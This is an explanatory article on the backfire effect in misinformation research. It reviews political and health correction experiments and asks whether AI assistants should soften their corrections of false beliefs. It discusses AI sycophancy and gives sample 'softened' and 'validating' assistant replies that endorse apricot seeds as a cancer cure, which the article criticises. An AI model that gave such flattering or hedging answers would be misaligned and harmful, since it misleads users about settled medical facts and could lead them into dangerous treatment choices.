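# The Backfire Effect and How AI Should Correct False Beliefs

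## The backfire effect and the argument for softer AI answers

The backfire effect is a proposed phenomenon in which telling someone that a belief is false makes them believe it more. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for it for about two decades, mostly by showing people news stories and fact-checks. The idea spread well beyond universities after two American political scientists, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, published their experiments in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Many people concluded that they should correct false beliefs gently, indirectly, or not at all. The same lesson might apply to AI systems, because people bring false beliefs to chatbots too, and a company that trains a chatbot has to decide how plainly the chatbot should disagree.

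### Three ways to answer

Suppose a user whose mother has just been diagnosed with cancer tells an AI assistant that apricot seeds cure the disease, and asks where to buy them.

The assistant could give a courteous correction, which says plainly but kindly that the claim is false: "I'm sorry about your mother, and I understand wanting to try anything that might help. But apricot seeds don't cure cancer. Doctors have tested amygdalin, the compound in them, and found no benefit, and the body turns it into cyanide."

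It could give a softened correction, which hedges the verdict, delays it or mixes it with praise: "That's such a thoughtful idea, and apricot seeds do contain some fascinating natural compounds. The evidence on cancer is still debated, though, so it may be worth raising with her doctor at some point."

Or it could give a validating answer, which approves of the claim without correcting it: "What a lovely way to support her! Many people swear by apricot seeds as a natural remedy, and most health-food shops sell them."

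The courteous and softened answers are both warm, but the courteous one is warm toward the user and the softened one toward the claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models (the systems behind chatbots) respond to factual errors, sorts the phrases in a model's answer into explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise ("excellent and insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding"). All four categories concern the user's statement, so sympathy for the user's mother falls under none of them. The courteous answer explicitly refutes the claim, while the softened answer praises it and then pushes back only indirectly. The validating answer contains only praise and confirmation.

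The user in this example assumed that apricot seeds work and asked only about shops, which makes it easy for an assistant to skip the correction. Even an assistant that only listed shops would come close to validating the claim, because it would be treating the claim as settled.

### What counts as backfire

A misbelief is a belief about a matter of fact that clear evidence and expert opinion contradict. Nyhan and Reifler used a slightly broader category, misperceptions, which also covered beliefs that the evidence merely fails to support. They included the belief that Iraq had hidden or moved its weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, because the official American report on Iraq's weapons gave it no support. Other researchers had treated that belief as an interpretation of the fact that nobody found any weapons.

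The narrower definition suits a discussion of softening because an assistant that hedges about an open question is being accurate. "Still debated" accurately describes many medical claims, but saying it about apricot seeds misreports the evidence.

A correction is a message that says a claim is false, usually with the reason and the true account. Researchers tend to write short, rather dry corrections for their experiments. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, used a fixed format of about 60 words that repeated the claim, stated "This is false", and then gave two or three sentences of explanation citing a reputable source. One of their corrections told Americans that Marmite, a salty British spread, is made from yeast, not meat.

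A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves someone believing a false claim more strongly than they would have without it. Some authors call this a boomerang effect or backlash. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide for people who correct misinformation, also counts greater reliance on the claim as a backfire effect. Under that wider definition, a correction would also backfire if a user stopped saying they believed in apricot seeds but relied on them more when choosing a treatment.

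People use the word much more loosely than this, often for any correction that disappoints. Say the user rates the apricot claim at 8 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), and would have stayed at 8 without a correction. A correction could disappoint in several ways without backfiring.

If the rating stays at 8, the correction failed but did no harm to the user's beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler distinguished this from backfire in their predictions. Among the people it targets, a correction that fails doesn't change the false belief, while one that backfires strengthens it.

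The rating might instead fall to 5. The user now half accepts that the seeds are useless, but still wonders, when a neighbour recovers from cancer, whether the neighbour was eating them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People still partly rely on false information after a correction, so their belief falls but not to zero.

The rating might also drop to 3 on the day of the correction and climb back to 8 over the following months. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) call this belief regression. The correction worked but its effect didn't last, and repeating it might be enough to fix that.

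Finally, the user might drop to 2 and stay there while still thinking that oncologists are too quick to sneer at natural remedies. The factual belief has improved, but the related opinion hasn't changed. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, describes the political version, in which people accept an unwelcome fact and then assign the blame for it in whatever way suits their side. Someone who hoped the correction would change the opinion may feel that it failed, even though it corrected the factual belief.

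These distinctions can blur further because studies measure different outcomes. Some measure how strongly people believe a claim, some measure what they intend to do, and some count how often people rely on the claim when answering questions about a story. If the apricot correction annoyed the user so much that they became less willing to follow their doctor's advice, that would be a bad result, but it would not show that their belief in the seeds had grown stronger.

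### Why a comparison group is needed

The definition compares a corrected person's belief with what it would have been without the correction. Nobody can observe that second belief, so researchers estimate it by comparing groups.

The numbers below are made up. Two groups rate the claim "apricot seeds cure cancer" from 0 to 10, and rate it again three weeks later. One group reads a correction right after the first rating, and the other reads nothing. The corrected group gives the same average ratings in every row.

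| | Corrected group | Comparison group | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4.0, then 4.6 | 4.0, then 5.2 | 0.6 lower (it helped) |
| Case B | 4.0, then 4.6 | 4.0, then 4.6 | none |
| Case C | 4.0, then 4.6 | 4.0, then 4.0 | 0.6 higher (backfire) |

The last column is the change in the corrected group minus the change in the comparison group, which in Case A is 0.6 minus 1.2. Perhaps a celebrity praised apricot seeds on television between the two ratings, so belief rose in both groups, and the correction prevented half of the rise. In Case B, belief rose by the same amount with or without a correction. Only Case C shows backfire. Someone who looked only at the corrected group would see belief rise in all three cases and would probably conclude that every correction had backfired.

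Researchers call this kind of comparison group a test-retest control. Its members rate the same claims twice with no correction in between, which shows how much ratings change by chance. The change is larger than one might expect. A person with no firm view on apricot seeds may give a rating of 3 one week and 5 another, and people who start near the bottom of the scale have more room to move up than down.

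The same care applies when a study counts the people whose beliefs changed instead of averaging the changes. *When Truth Misleads* (2026), a study of corrections that adapt to their audience, measures a "backfire rate", the share of observations in which belief moved away from the correct position after the intervention. That share could be identical in Case A and Case C, so it is informative only when compared with the share of uncorrected people who moved the same way.

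A single conversation is even weaker evidence of backfire, because it doesn't show what the user would have believed without the correction. The apricot user might answer a correction with an angry paragraph and three testimonials, which someone reading the transcript could take for backfire. But people also argue while they are changing their minds, so arguing back doesn't show that the belief has grown stronger.

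### Two proposed causes

Worldview backfire is supposed to happen when a correction threatens a person's identity or values, so they think up counterarguments and end up with more reasons for the belief than they started with. Familiarity backfire would come from repeating the false claim in order to correct it. "Apricot seeds do NOT cure cancer" still mentions the seeds and the cure together, and claims that sound familiar tend to feel true.

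These two accounts call for different remedies. If a correction backfires because it threatens the user's identity, a gentler verdict might provoke fewer counterarguments. If it backfires because it repeats the myth, softer wording doesn't help, and the answer should describe what does treat cancer without mentioning the seeds. The softened answer above repeats the myth just as the courteous one does, and also says something nice about it. The case for softening therefore has to rest mainly on worldview backfire.

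### The argument for softening

Fact-checkers faced this argument before it was applied to AI. In its briefing *Does the "backfire effect" exist*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes the worry that there is no point correcting a false claim if the correction only makes people double down. Swire-Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that backfire is "often used as a reason not to correct misinformation".

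The backfire effect also influenced how Facebook handled false news. In December 2017 the company stopped putting "Disputed" flags on false stories and began showing related articles beside them. Lyons (2017) explained in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* that research had shown a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". The related articles gave context without a verdict, which makes them a kind of softened correction. Facebook also judged the change by how often people shared the stories, which doesn't measure whether they believed them. The idea still has support in 2026. *When Truth Misleads* argues that over-specified fact-checks can harden false beliefs, and that framing fitted to the audience can prevent this.

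Carried over to an AI assistant, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Plain correction often entrenches the misbelief.
2. Softened or validating wording avoids this.
3. So softened or validating wording leaves people with more accurate beliefs.
4. So an AI system should use it.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it, is a much worse reason for softening an answer. People generally like agreement, so a system that learns from their approval may pick up the habit. The validating answer about apricot seeds would read the same whether a developer had chosen it to inform the user or the system had learned it by pleasing people. Anyone arguing for softer answers therefore needs evidence about what users end up believing, rather than how satisfied they are.

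To support Premise 1, we need experiments that have a comparison group and test many different claims, including ones people care about. They must show that plain corrections often backfire, because a rare effect would not support a general policy. Nyhan complains that readers took the 2010 experiments to show that all corrections are counterproductive, when he and Reifler had concluded only that corrections can sometimes increase a misbelief in the group most inclined to hold it. The experiments must also separate plainness from rudeness. If people hold a belief more firmly after a message that calls them idiots, that is evidence against insults and doesn't count against plain corrections made courteously.

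To test premise 2, researchers would need at least four groups: one that gets no answer, and one each for the courteous, softened and validating answers. Softening avoids backfire if people who read the softened answer end up no more convinced of the false belief than those who read nothing. They should also ask readers what they took the answer to say, because a user who accepts a hedged correction without protest may not have noticed that it was a correction.

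Validating answers are harder to justify, because an assistant's endorsement could by itself strengthen a false belief. An answer with no correct information also seems unlikely to make anyone's beliefs more accurate. A defender might say that validation builds rapport and that the correction can come later in the conversation. A test of that approach would have to cover the whole conversation and count everyone who left to buy apricot seeds before seeing the correction.

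Premise 3 does not follow from the two before it, even if both are true, because a softer answer can avoid raising anyone's belief and still lower belief less than a plain correction does. Suppose a plain correction given to 100 believers in apricot seeds lowers belief by 3 points in 80 of them and raises it by 1 point in the other 20. It backfires for one person in five, but the average belief still falls by 2.2 points. Softened wording that lowers everyone's belief by half a point would avoid backfire completely, but the average fall would be much smaller. Supporting premise 3 requires a direct comparison of final beliefs after each kind of answer, preferably weeks later.

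These numbers don't rule out a narrower version of the argument. If an assistant could pick out the 20 in advance and soften its answer only for them, the average fall would grow from 2.2 points to 2.5. Unlike a newspaper, an assistant can tailor its answers because it responds to one person at a time. To support such a policy, studies would have to show repeatedly that the same sort of person backfires. Researchers would also have to name the group before looking at the data, because anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find a subgroup whose belief rose by chance.

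The step to 4 is partly a moral judgment, and belief ratings can't settle it. It assumes that an assistant should use whatever wording produces the most accurate beliefs, even if that means telling the user that a settled question is still debated. Someone could grant every earlier premise and still think the user is owed a straight answer. Experiments could still inform the choice by testing whether people who discover that an assistant has been softening its verdicts then trust its other answers less, and whether someone in the user's position buys the seeds anyway after reading "still debated".

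## Corrections that challenge political identity

The case for softer answers rests mainly on worldview backfire, and the early evidence for it came mostly from politics. In the best-known experiments, run in 2005 and 2006, about 330 American students read news stories about the Iraq war, tax cuts and stem cells. Other researchers have since looked for the effect in much larger samples, and some expected to find it.

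### How counterarguments could strengthen a belief

A conservative American in 2005 who supports Bush and the Iraq War might believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The Bush administration had given those weapons as a main reason for the war. This person then reads in a newspaper that the CIA has concluded the weapons weren't there.

The reader dislikes the report because it makes the war look like a mistake. People tend to examine unwelcome claims more harshly than welcome ones, so the reader looks for flaws in it. The reader remembers that Saddam Hussein used poison gas in the 1980s, so he once had such weapons, and that Iraq has plenty of desert where they could be buried. The reader may not have thought about either point for months, but both are now fresh in mind, alongside only one point against them. If a survey then asks whether Iraq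 had the weapons, the reader answers from whatever is in mind and sounds surer than before.

Nyhan and Reifler took this account from earlier research on how voters handle political arguments. It predicts that belief will rise only if the reader's counterarguments more than cancel the correction. Someone who thinks of one decent objection may end up believing what they did before, so the correction fails without backfiring. Nyhan and Reifler also expected a limit, because even a motivated person should eventually accept the correction if the evidence is clear and there is enough of it. The theory therefore allows corrections to work, fail or backfire, and only experiments could show how common each outcome is.

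### The student experiments

Nyhan and Reifler recruited psychology students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part online for course credit. In fall 2005, 130 of them read a mock Associated Press story about a campaign speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Bush spoke of a risk that Saddam would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest to readers that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. A randomly chosen group also read a paragraph reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to make them. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons.

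The correction made no detectable difference over the whole sample. The backfire appeared when Nyhan and Reifler divided the students by their politics. Among the 33 who placed themselves right of centre, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among the other 97 students, 13% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 22% of those who did not.

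The doubling is based on very few students. The percentages would fit, for example, 6 of 19 conservatives who saw no correction and 9 of 14 who saw one. If three of those nine had answered differently, the 64% would have been 43%.

Percentages also throw away information, since they count only who agreed and not how strongly. Nyhan and Reifler therefore based their main analysis on a regression, a formula whose numbers a computer adjusts until it matches the students' answers as closely as possible:

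belief = b₀ + b₁ × correction + b₂ × ideology + b₃ × (correction × ideology) + b₄ × knowledge

Belief is the rating from 1 to 5. Correction is 1 for students who read the extra paragraph and 0 for the rest. Ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), and knowledge is a score on a short political quiz. To find what the correction did for a particular kind of student, work out the formula with correction set to 1, then with correction set to 0, and subtract. Everything that doesn't involve the correction cancels, leaving b₁ + b₃ × ideology. The 2005 answers gave:

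effect of the correction = 0.240 + 0.359 × ideology

A student who chose "conservative" has an ideology of 2, so the effect is 0.240 + 0.718, or about +0.96. The correction therefore raised that student's predicted belief by nearly a full point on a five-point scale. For a very liberal student, the effect is 0.240 − 1.077, or about −0.84, so the correction worked well, lowering predicted belief.

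This formula is a straight line, which can hide unevenness in the answers it was fitted to. Kristin Sainani, a Stanford professor who teaches statistics, downloaded the original data and re-ran the analysis for her podcast Normal Curves. She reproduced the published numbers, then looked at the average for each group of students. Most of the backfire came from students who had chosen "conservative", whose average belief was 2.8 among the five who didn't read the correction and 4.2 among the five who did. Only four students in the whole study called themselves very conservative, and none of them read the correction, so the formula's prediction of a 1.3-point backfire for such people is extrapolated from the responses of less conservative students who did.

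Small groups are a particular problem here because Nyhan and Reifler measured beliefs only after the students had read the story. They did this because people who have just given one answer tend to stick to it, which would hide any effect. But with five people on each side, a couple of firm believers could easily have landed in the corrected group by luck, and without an earlier measurement the researchers couldn't have detected it.

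Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in spring 2006 with 197 students, and the weapons result reversed. The effect of the correction was −0.157 − 0.258 × ideology, or −0.67 for the same "conservative" student. The correction had lowered belief, and most among conservatives.

The 2006 students also read stories on two other subjects. One quoted Bush as saying that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, a claim that economists overwhelmingly reject. The other quoted two Democrats, John Kerry and John Edwards, suggesting that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. Nyhan and Reifler included the stem cell story to see whether liberals would backfire too. Here is what the formulas give for three kinds of student, where a minus sign means that the correction lowered the false belief:

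| Experiment | Liberal (−2) | Centrist (0) | Conservative (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2005 | −0.48 | +0.24 | +0.96 |
| Iraqi weapons, 2006 | +0.36 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Tax cuts, 2006 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Stem cells, 2006 | −0.06 | −0.40 | −0.73 |

The tax-cut correction backfired among conservatives. Their agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% (among 60 students), while everyone else's fell from 31% to 28%. The stem cell correction worked for centrists and conservatives but had almost no effect on liberals, its target group, though it didn't backfire. A fifth experiment, which Nyhan and Reifler mention only in a footnote, corrected the film-maker Michael Moore's claim that the United States had gone to war in Afghanistan for the sake of a gas pipeline. That correction had no significant effect, so two of the five experiments produced a backfire.

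The +0.36 for liberals in 2006 would mean that they became more convinced that Iraq had weapons after reading that it had none, which a threat to their identity can hardly explain. When Nyhan and Reifler checked the raw answers of left-of-centre students, they found no clear difference between the corrected and uncorrected groups. The model fits a straight line, and a line that falls steeply on the right has to be higher on the left, however the students on the left answered.

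### Why the weapons result reversed

Nyhan and Reifler offered several explanations. The Bush administration had stopped relying on weapons as its reason for the war, and the share of Republicans nationally who believed the weapons existed had fallen from 47% in October 2004 to 41% in March 2006. Conservatives also cared less about Iraq than before, so they may not have bothered to argue with the correction.

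To test that last idea, Nyhan and Reifler looked again at the students who had named Iraq as the country's most important problem. Among the conservatives in this group the correction failed, and the estimate pointed towards backfire but fell just short of significance (the usual standard for ruling out chance). But only 34 students had named Iraq, eight of them right of centre, and they admitted that this "pushes the data to the limit". They had also thought of the test after seeing the results. Political change may well have caused the reversal, but so may chance, and we can't tell which from these data.

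Wording is another possible explanation, which Nyhan and Reifler raised themselves. The 2005 question asked students whether they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. The 2005 correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical stockpiles, so a student reading quickly might remember something about Saddam destroying weapons and tick "agree". In 2006, both the sentence about destruction and the clause about hiding or destroying weapons were removed, and the backfire did not recur. Wording can't fully explain the result, since liberals read the same words, but conservatives may have been readier to interpret an ambiguous question that way.

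The tax-cut correction was also ambiguous. It said that revenue had fallen for three years and then "rebounded slightly", and it referred to "recent increases". A conservative who was asked whether the tax cuts had increased revenue could find some support in the correction for answering yes.

Neither correction said outright that Bush was wrong. Nyhan and Reifler chose this format because people usually meet corrections inside news reports that present two sides, and they expected such reports to be easier to resist than a flat statement of fact. The 2010 paper is therefore poor evidence for softer AI answers, since its two famous backfires followed corrections that were less direct than "apricot seeds don't cure cancer". An assistant that hedged its verdict would make its corrections more like the ones in the experiments. Three other experiments used the same format and found no backfire,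 so indirectness doesn't reliably cause the effect, but the experiments give no reason to think that it prevents it.

Nyhan and Reifler tested some other explanations. In 2005 they had half the students write about their own deaths, to see whether fear after the September 11 attacks was making people cling to their beliefs. In 2006 they labelled the stories as coming from either the *New York Times* or Fox News, to see whether conservatives were reacting to a newspaper they considered hostile. Neither change made a detectable difference, although the change of source label may have been too subtle to matter. They never measured counterarguing, but inferred it from the beliefs people ended up with.

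### Other early reports

The idea predates 2010. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, trace it to a 1944 book on American voters, which mentioned in passing a few "boomerangs" among people who resented what they read. Interest in finding examples grew much stronger after 2010.

A 2013 study tested a correction of the "death panels" myth, the false claim that President Obama's health reform would create panels to decide who deserved care. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, had popularised the claim. Nyhan explains that the proposal behind the rumour would have paid for voluntary conversations with doctors about end-of-life care. The study, by a physician and the two political scientists who ran the 2010 experiments, found that the correction worked for most people but backfired among Palin's admirers who also knew a lot about politics.

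Knowledgeable partisans are a narrow group, and they aren't the group that backfired before. In the 2010 experiments, Nyhan and Reifler checked whether political knowledge changed how conservatives and liberals responded to corrections, and it didn't. If knowledgeable partisans are the ones who backfire, the effect should have appeared in those experiments too.

The effects reported in the vaccine studies also come from subgroups. In 2014 Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues told American parents that vaccines don't cause autism, and in 2015 Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar experiment on the myth that the flu vaccine gives people the flu. According to Guess and Coppock, the corrections made people who were already averse to vaccines less likely to say they would vaccinate. This was a backfire in intention rather than belief, and Normal Curves notes that the autism correction didn't seem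 to increase belief that vaccines cause autism. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that both studies asked about intentions instead of tracking who got vaccinated, and tested only official American wording.

Perhaps these parents accepted the correction and then thought of other reasons to refuse. That would fit the counterargument account well, except that the parents would be defending their decision rather than the false belief.

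### Larger tests of factual beliefs

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) changed more minds about the backfire effect than any other study. Wood and Porter had planned to map which issues caused backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. They tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired.

In a 2016 interview with the journalism institute Poynter, Wood said he and his co-author had tried to provoke a backfire. They ran experiments at the height of the presidential primaries, using the most controversial politicians and statements they could find. They also corrected claims that politicians had only implied, thinking this would annoy supporters more. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", and the correction pointed out that gun violence had roughly halved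 over 20 years. Critics called that unfair to Clinton, but her supporters still moved towards the facts. People accepted corrections more readily when these embarrassed the other side, so politics affected how far they moved, but it didn't make them move away from the facts.

An earlier version of the research, with 36 issues and 8,100 people, found one backfire, on Iraqi weapons. Poynter reports that it occurred with a convoluted survey question and disappeared when Wood and Porter used a simpler one. Chance would produce about one backfire in 36 tests at the usual statistical threshold, even if corrections had no effect. It's still suggestive that this one concerned the same subject as the 2005 backfire, and that simpler wording removed it, as it may have done in 2006.

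Sample size explains more convincingly than participants or timing why Wood and Porter found so little backfire. An effect of nearly a point on a five-point scale can easily appear by chance among ten people, but a real effect of that size would be hard to miss among thousands. Many of Wood and Porter's participants were adults from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, while the 2010 participants were students. But Nyhan and Reifler had argued that students tend to have weakly formed attitudes and to be easy to influence, which should make backfire less likely among students than among adults. Iraq had also become less contentious in the ten years between the studies, which might explain the missing backfire on Iraq, but not on the issues politicians were fighting over in the month of the later study.

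Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the flu vaccine experiment as part of a larger study on flu vaccines and did not find the backfire that the original had reported. This is weaker evidence against worldview backfire in general, because Haglin tested only one health message and the original effect had appeared only among people worried about side effects. The surrounding questions about vaccines might also have changed how people responded, and Haglin called for more studies. Still, the failed replication matters because the original flu study was one of the main supports for the effect after 2010.

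Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a statement by Donald Trump about crime, a study Nyhan describes in his 2021 review. The correction reduced false beliefs about how common crime was, whichever presidential candidate people supported. Trump's supporters accepted the figures even though the correction contradicted their own candidate on an issue he cared about, which is close to the situation the theory describes.

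Porter and Wood also worked with three other political scientists to repeat several earlier tests of misinformation and corrections during the 2020 presidential campaign, surveying the same people more than once. Corrections again made beliefs more accurate. The campaign was a very partisan time, so weak partisan feeling doesn't explain why the team didn't find worldview backfire.

### When opinions harden

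People might accept a factual correction but become more attached to a policy, such as a war or a tax cut. Because opinions have no correct answer, researchers use the term "backlash" rather than "backfire" when evidence or arguments for one side move people towards the other. Wood and Porter saw no sign of backlash. They told Poynter that people who saw corrections held the same policy preferences as people who didn't.

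A classic experiment from 1979 suggested that evidence hardens opinions. Researchers showed students one report with evidence that the death penalty deters crime and another with evidence that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more supportive, and opponents said they had become more opposed. But all the students read both reports, so the experiment couldn't show how evidence for only one side would have affected them.

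Guess and Coppock repeated that experiment and added the missing groups. Some people read two reports finding that the death penalty deters crime, some read two finding that it doesn't, and others read mixed or inconclusive pairs. The researchers used seven-point scales to measure people's opinion of the death penalty and their factual belief about whether it reduces crime. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence, rather than two against, raised belief in deterrence by about a point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty moved in the same direction, but less.

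They ran two further experiments. In the first, people watched videos for or against raising the American minimum wage. Supporters who watched two videos against it wanted a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour wanted about 60 cents more than opponents who watched one from each side. In the second, 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample looked at graphs on gun laws in June 2016, shortly after a gunman had killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, when the subject seemed especially likely to provoke backlash. The graphs hardly moved people's views on specific policies, but graphs suggesting that gun laws don't work lowered general support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them.

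Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The one exception was tiny and well within the range of chance. The minimum-wage experiment had 1,169 participants and the death-penalty experiment had 686, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a note that corrects minor errors in the article without changing its conclusions.

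In a more recent study of chatbots, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do think they saw backfire. They asked 336 Americans to rate, from 1 to 8, whether defence spending should go down or up. Each person then chatted with one of three bots. One argued for lower spending, one argued for higher spending, and one stayed neutral. The bots corrected no false belief, since how much to spend on defence is a matter of values as well as facts.

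On average, people moved the way the bots pushed them. Ratings fell by 0.44 after the bot that pushed for cuts, fell by 0.25 after the neutral bot and rose by 0.18 after the bot that pushed for more. But Wise and colleagues reported that a third of conservatives resisted the bot that pushed for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the one that pushed for more. They suggested that backfire may be less rare in conversations about values than in factual corrections.

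The neutral bot allows a fairer count, because some people change their ratings after any conversation:

| Moved away from the opposing bot's position | After the opposing bot | Same move after the neutral bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who raised their rating | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals who lowered their rating | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

For conservatives, the difference is three people. For liberals, there is no sign of backfire. The "over half" refers to 32 liberals whom the researchers classed as showing "backfire/entrenchment", but those 32 hadn't changed their ratings at all. After the neutral bot, 74% of liberals didn't change theirs, so liberals were more likely to change their ratings after talking to the bot that argued for more spending. One participant whom Wise and colleagues present as a case of backfire wrote that the choice "hasn't changed at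 all" and that talking to the bot had "crystalized my thinking".

That remark does seem to fit the counterargument account, since the participant came away with more reasons for an old opinion, which might make it harder to change next time. But the participant's rating stayed at 5, and backfire requires a change in opinion. The study also lost 178 of the 514 people it recruited, some of them because they hadn't chatted for long enough. If people who disliked their bot were more likely to give up, the results from the remaining 336 would overstate how persuasive the bots were.

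### What defenders can still say

Someone who believes in worldview backfire can point out, as Guess and Coppock concede, that a group's average doesn't show how each member responded. If the average moves the wrong way, at least some members must have moved that way too. But the average can also move the right way when a correction backfires for a few members and persuades the rest.

Guess and Coppock looked for signs of such people. If evidence persuaded some participants and hardened others, opinions should spread further apart than they do in a group that saw no evidence. The spread didn't change in the gun experiment, but it grew in one comparison in the minimum-wage experiment. This could also happen if the videos persuaded some people much more than others. Guess and Coppock also used machine learning to predict each participant's response from everything they knew about that person.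 It predicted that some people would move away from the evidence, but these predictions were all too uncertain to rule out no effect.

So there may be people whose false beliefs grow stronger when corrected, but researchers have been unable to identify them, even with thousands of participants and detailed questionnaires. An assistant therefore can't soften its answers only for these people, and their possible existence does little to support softening until they can be identified.

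Another defence is that Iraq in 2005 was a special case. Porter suggested this to Poynter, describing the war as an issue that had stirred intense feeling for years under an intensely partisan administration. On this view, the 2005 result was real, and nobody has since found a subject that matters as much to people. The 2006 reversal weakens this defence but doesn't refute it, because support for the war was shifting. But Porter also reasonably concluded that an effect that requires a war like that one can't be a general fact about how people respond to corrections.

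The strongest remaining defence of the backfire effect is that surveys may not reproduce the conditions that cause it. People taking surveys sit alone, read fairly dry material and have nobody to lose face to. Mechanical Turk workers may also be especially keen to please. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence could still drive people apart where opponents routinely insult each other, but they leave that for others to test. Wood and Porter offer an explanation for why backfire would be rare in surveys. As Flynn and Li describe it in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a short research summary for public relations professionals, most people avoid the mental effort of arguing with a correction. They might well make that effort if an opponent were shouting at them.

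If that's right, it gives an AI assistant a good reason to be polite but not much reason to hedge. A private chat with a polite assistant also looks more like a survey than a heated argument.

Finally, nearly all of this research involves Americans judging American politics. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) rightly cautions that Wood and Porter's results don't show that backfire never happens with other attitudes or in other countries. We therefore can't use either these studies or the 2010 experiments to decide whether to soften corrections about, say, religion in India.

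### How the finding outgrew the evidence

Other scholars had cited the 2010 paper 462 times by November 2016, according to Poynter, and Normal Curves puts the later total above 4,000. The paper's conclusion was modest, but others turned its two results among conservative students into a claim about people in general. In his 2021 review, Nyhan gives the example of ABC News, which told its audience that when facts contradict our beliefs, "the facts are either ignored or twisted to support our positions".

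Nyhan also objects to a more tempting reading, in which people used the backfire effect to explain why false beliefs last so long. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still thought that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Journalists had been correcting this claim for more than a decade, so it was easy to conclude that the corrections were making things worse.

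But a belief can survive for years without any correction backfiring if the believers never see the correction. Nyhan cites research on web browsing before the 2016 election. Of the people who read an article on an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

Politicians and friendly media can also repeat a claim faster than anyone corrects it. Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, after years of rumours that he had been born abroad. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level as the effect faded and the rumours continued. Comparing a poll taken before the release with one taken a year later would have wrongly suggested that the certificate had no effect.

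Nyhan now describes backfire effects as extremely rare in practice. In a radio interview that Normal Curves quotes, he said it would be "a terrible irony" if evidence against the backfire effect made him double down on it. In 2021 he advised worrying less about backfire and more about getting corrections to the people who hold the false belief. He thinks it would be best to discourage politicians from spreading false claims and tying them to people's identities.

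## Corrections that repeat the false claim

Worldview backfire is supposed to happen when people resist a correction, but familiarity backfire could happen even to somewho accepts it completely. For example, a reader might see the claim "apricot seeds cure cancer" labeled false, believe the label, and later forget it. When the claim comes up again a month later, the reader remembers only having heard it somewhere, which makes it sound true.

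### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Setting People Straight* (Schwarz et al., 2007) attributes it to how easy the statement is to read. A familiar sentence takes less effort than a new one. Readers take this ease as a sign that they have seen the claim before, and conclude that there's probably some truth to it. This is usually sensible, because widely shared beliefs come up more often than eccentric ones.

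People can misjudge a claim when something unrelated to its truth makes it easier to process. In experiments that Schwarz describes, people were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" when it was printed in dark blue than in a hard-to-read pale blue. They also judged "woes unite foes" to be truer than "woes unite enemies". Hearing one person repeat an opinion also made people think more of the public shared it.

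A correction that repeats a false claim can fail because people use different kinds of memory to recognise the claim and to remember that it was false. Recognition is nearly automatic and lasts well. Remembering where a claim appeared and that it was labelled false takes more effort, and these details fade sooner, especially in old age. Once people forget the label, a debunked claim feels as familiar to them as a confirmed one.

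But this doesn't guarantee a backfire. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reading the apricot correction adds half a point to belief by making the claim familiar, while remembering the verdict subtracts two points. At first, belief falls by a point and a half. If the reader's memory of the verdict fades until it subtracts only half a point, the two effects cancel out. Belief ends up higher than it would have been without the correction only if the verdict fades further.

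The theory therefore predicts that backfire will appear after a delay, particularly in older people, and after corrections that only call a claim false, which give readers little to remember. It should also be more likely with unfamiliar claims, because the first exposure to a claim increases its familiarity the most.

### The early evidence

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" to 32 younger adults and 32 adults aged 71 to 86. Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared for a second and a half. Participants saw some claims once and others three times. Half an hour or three days later, they said whether each claim was true, false or new.

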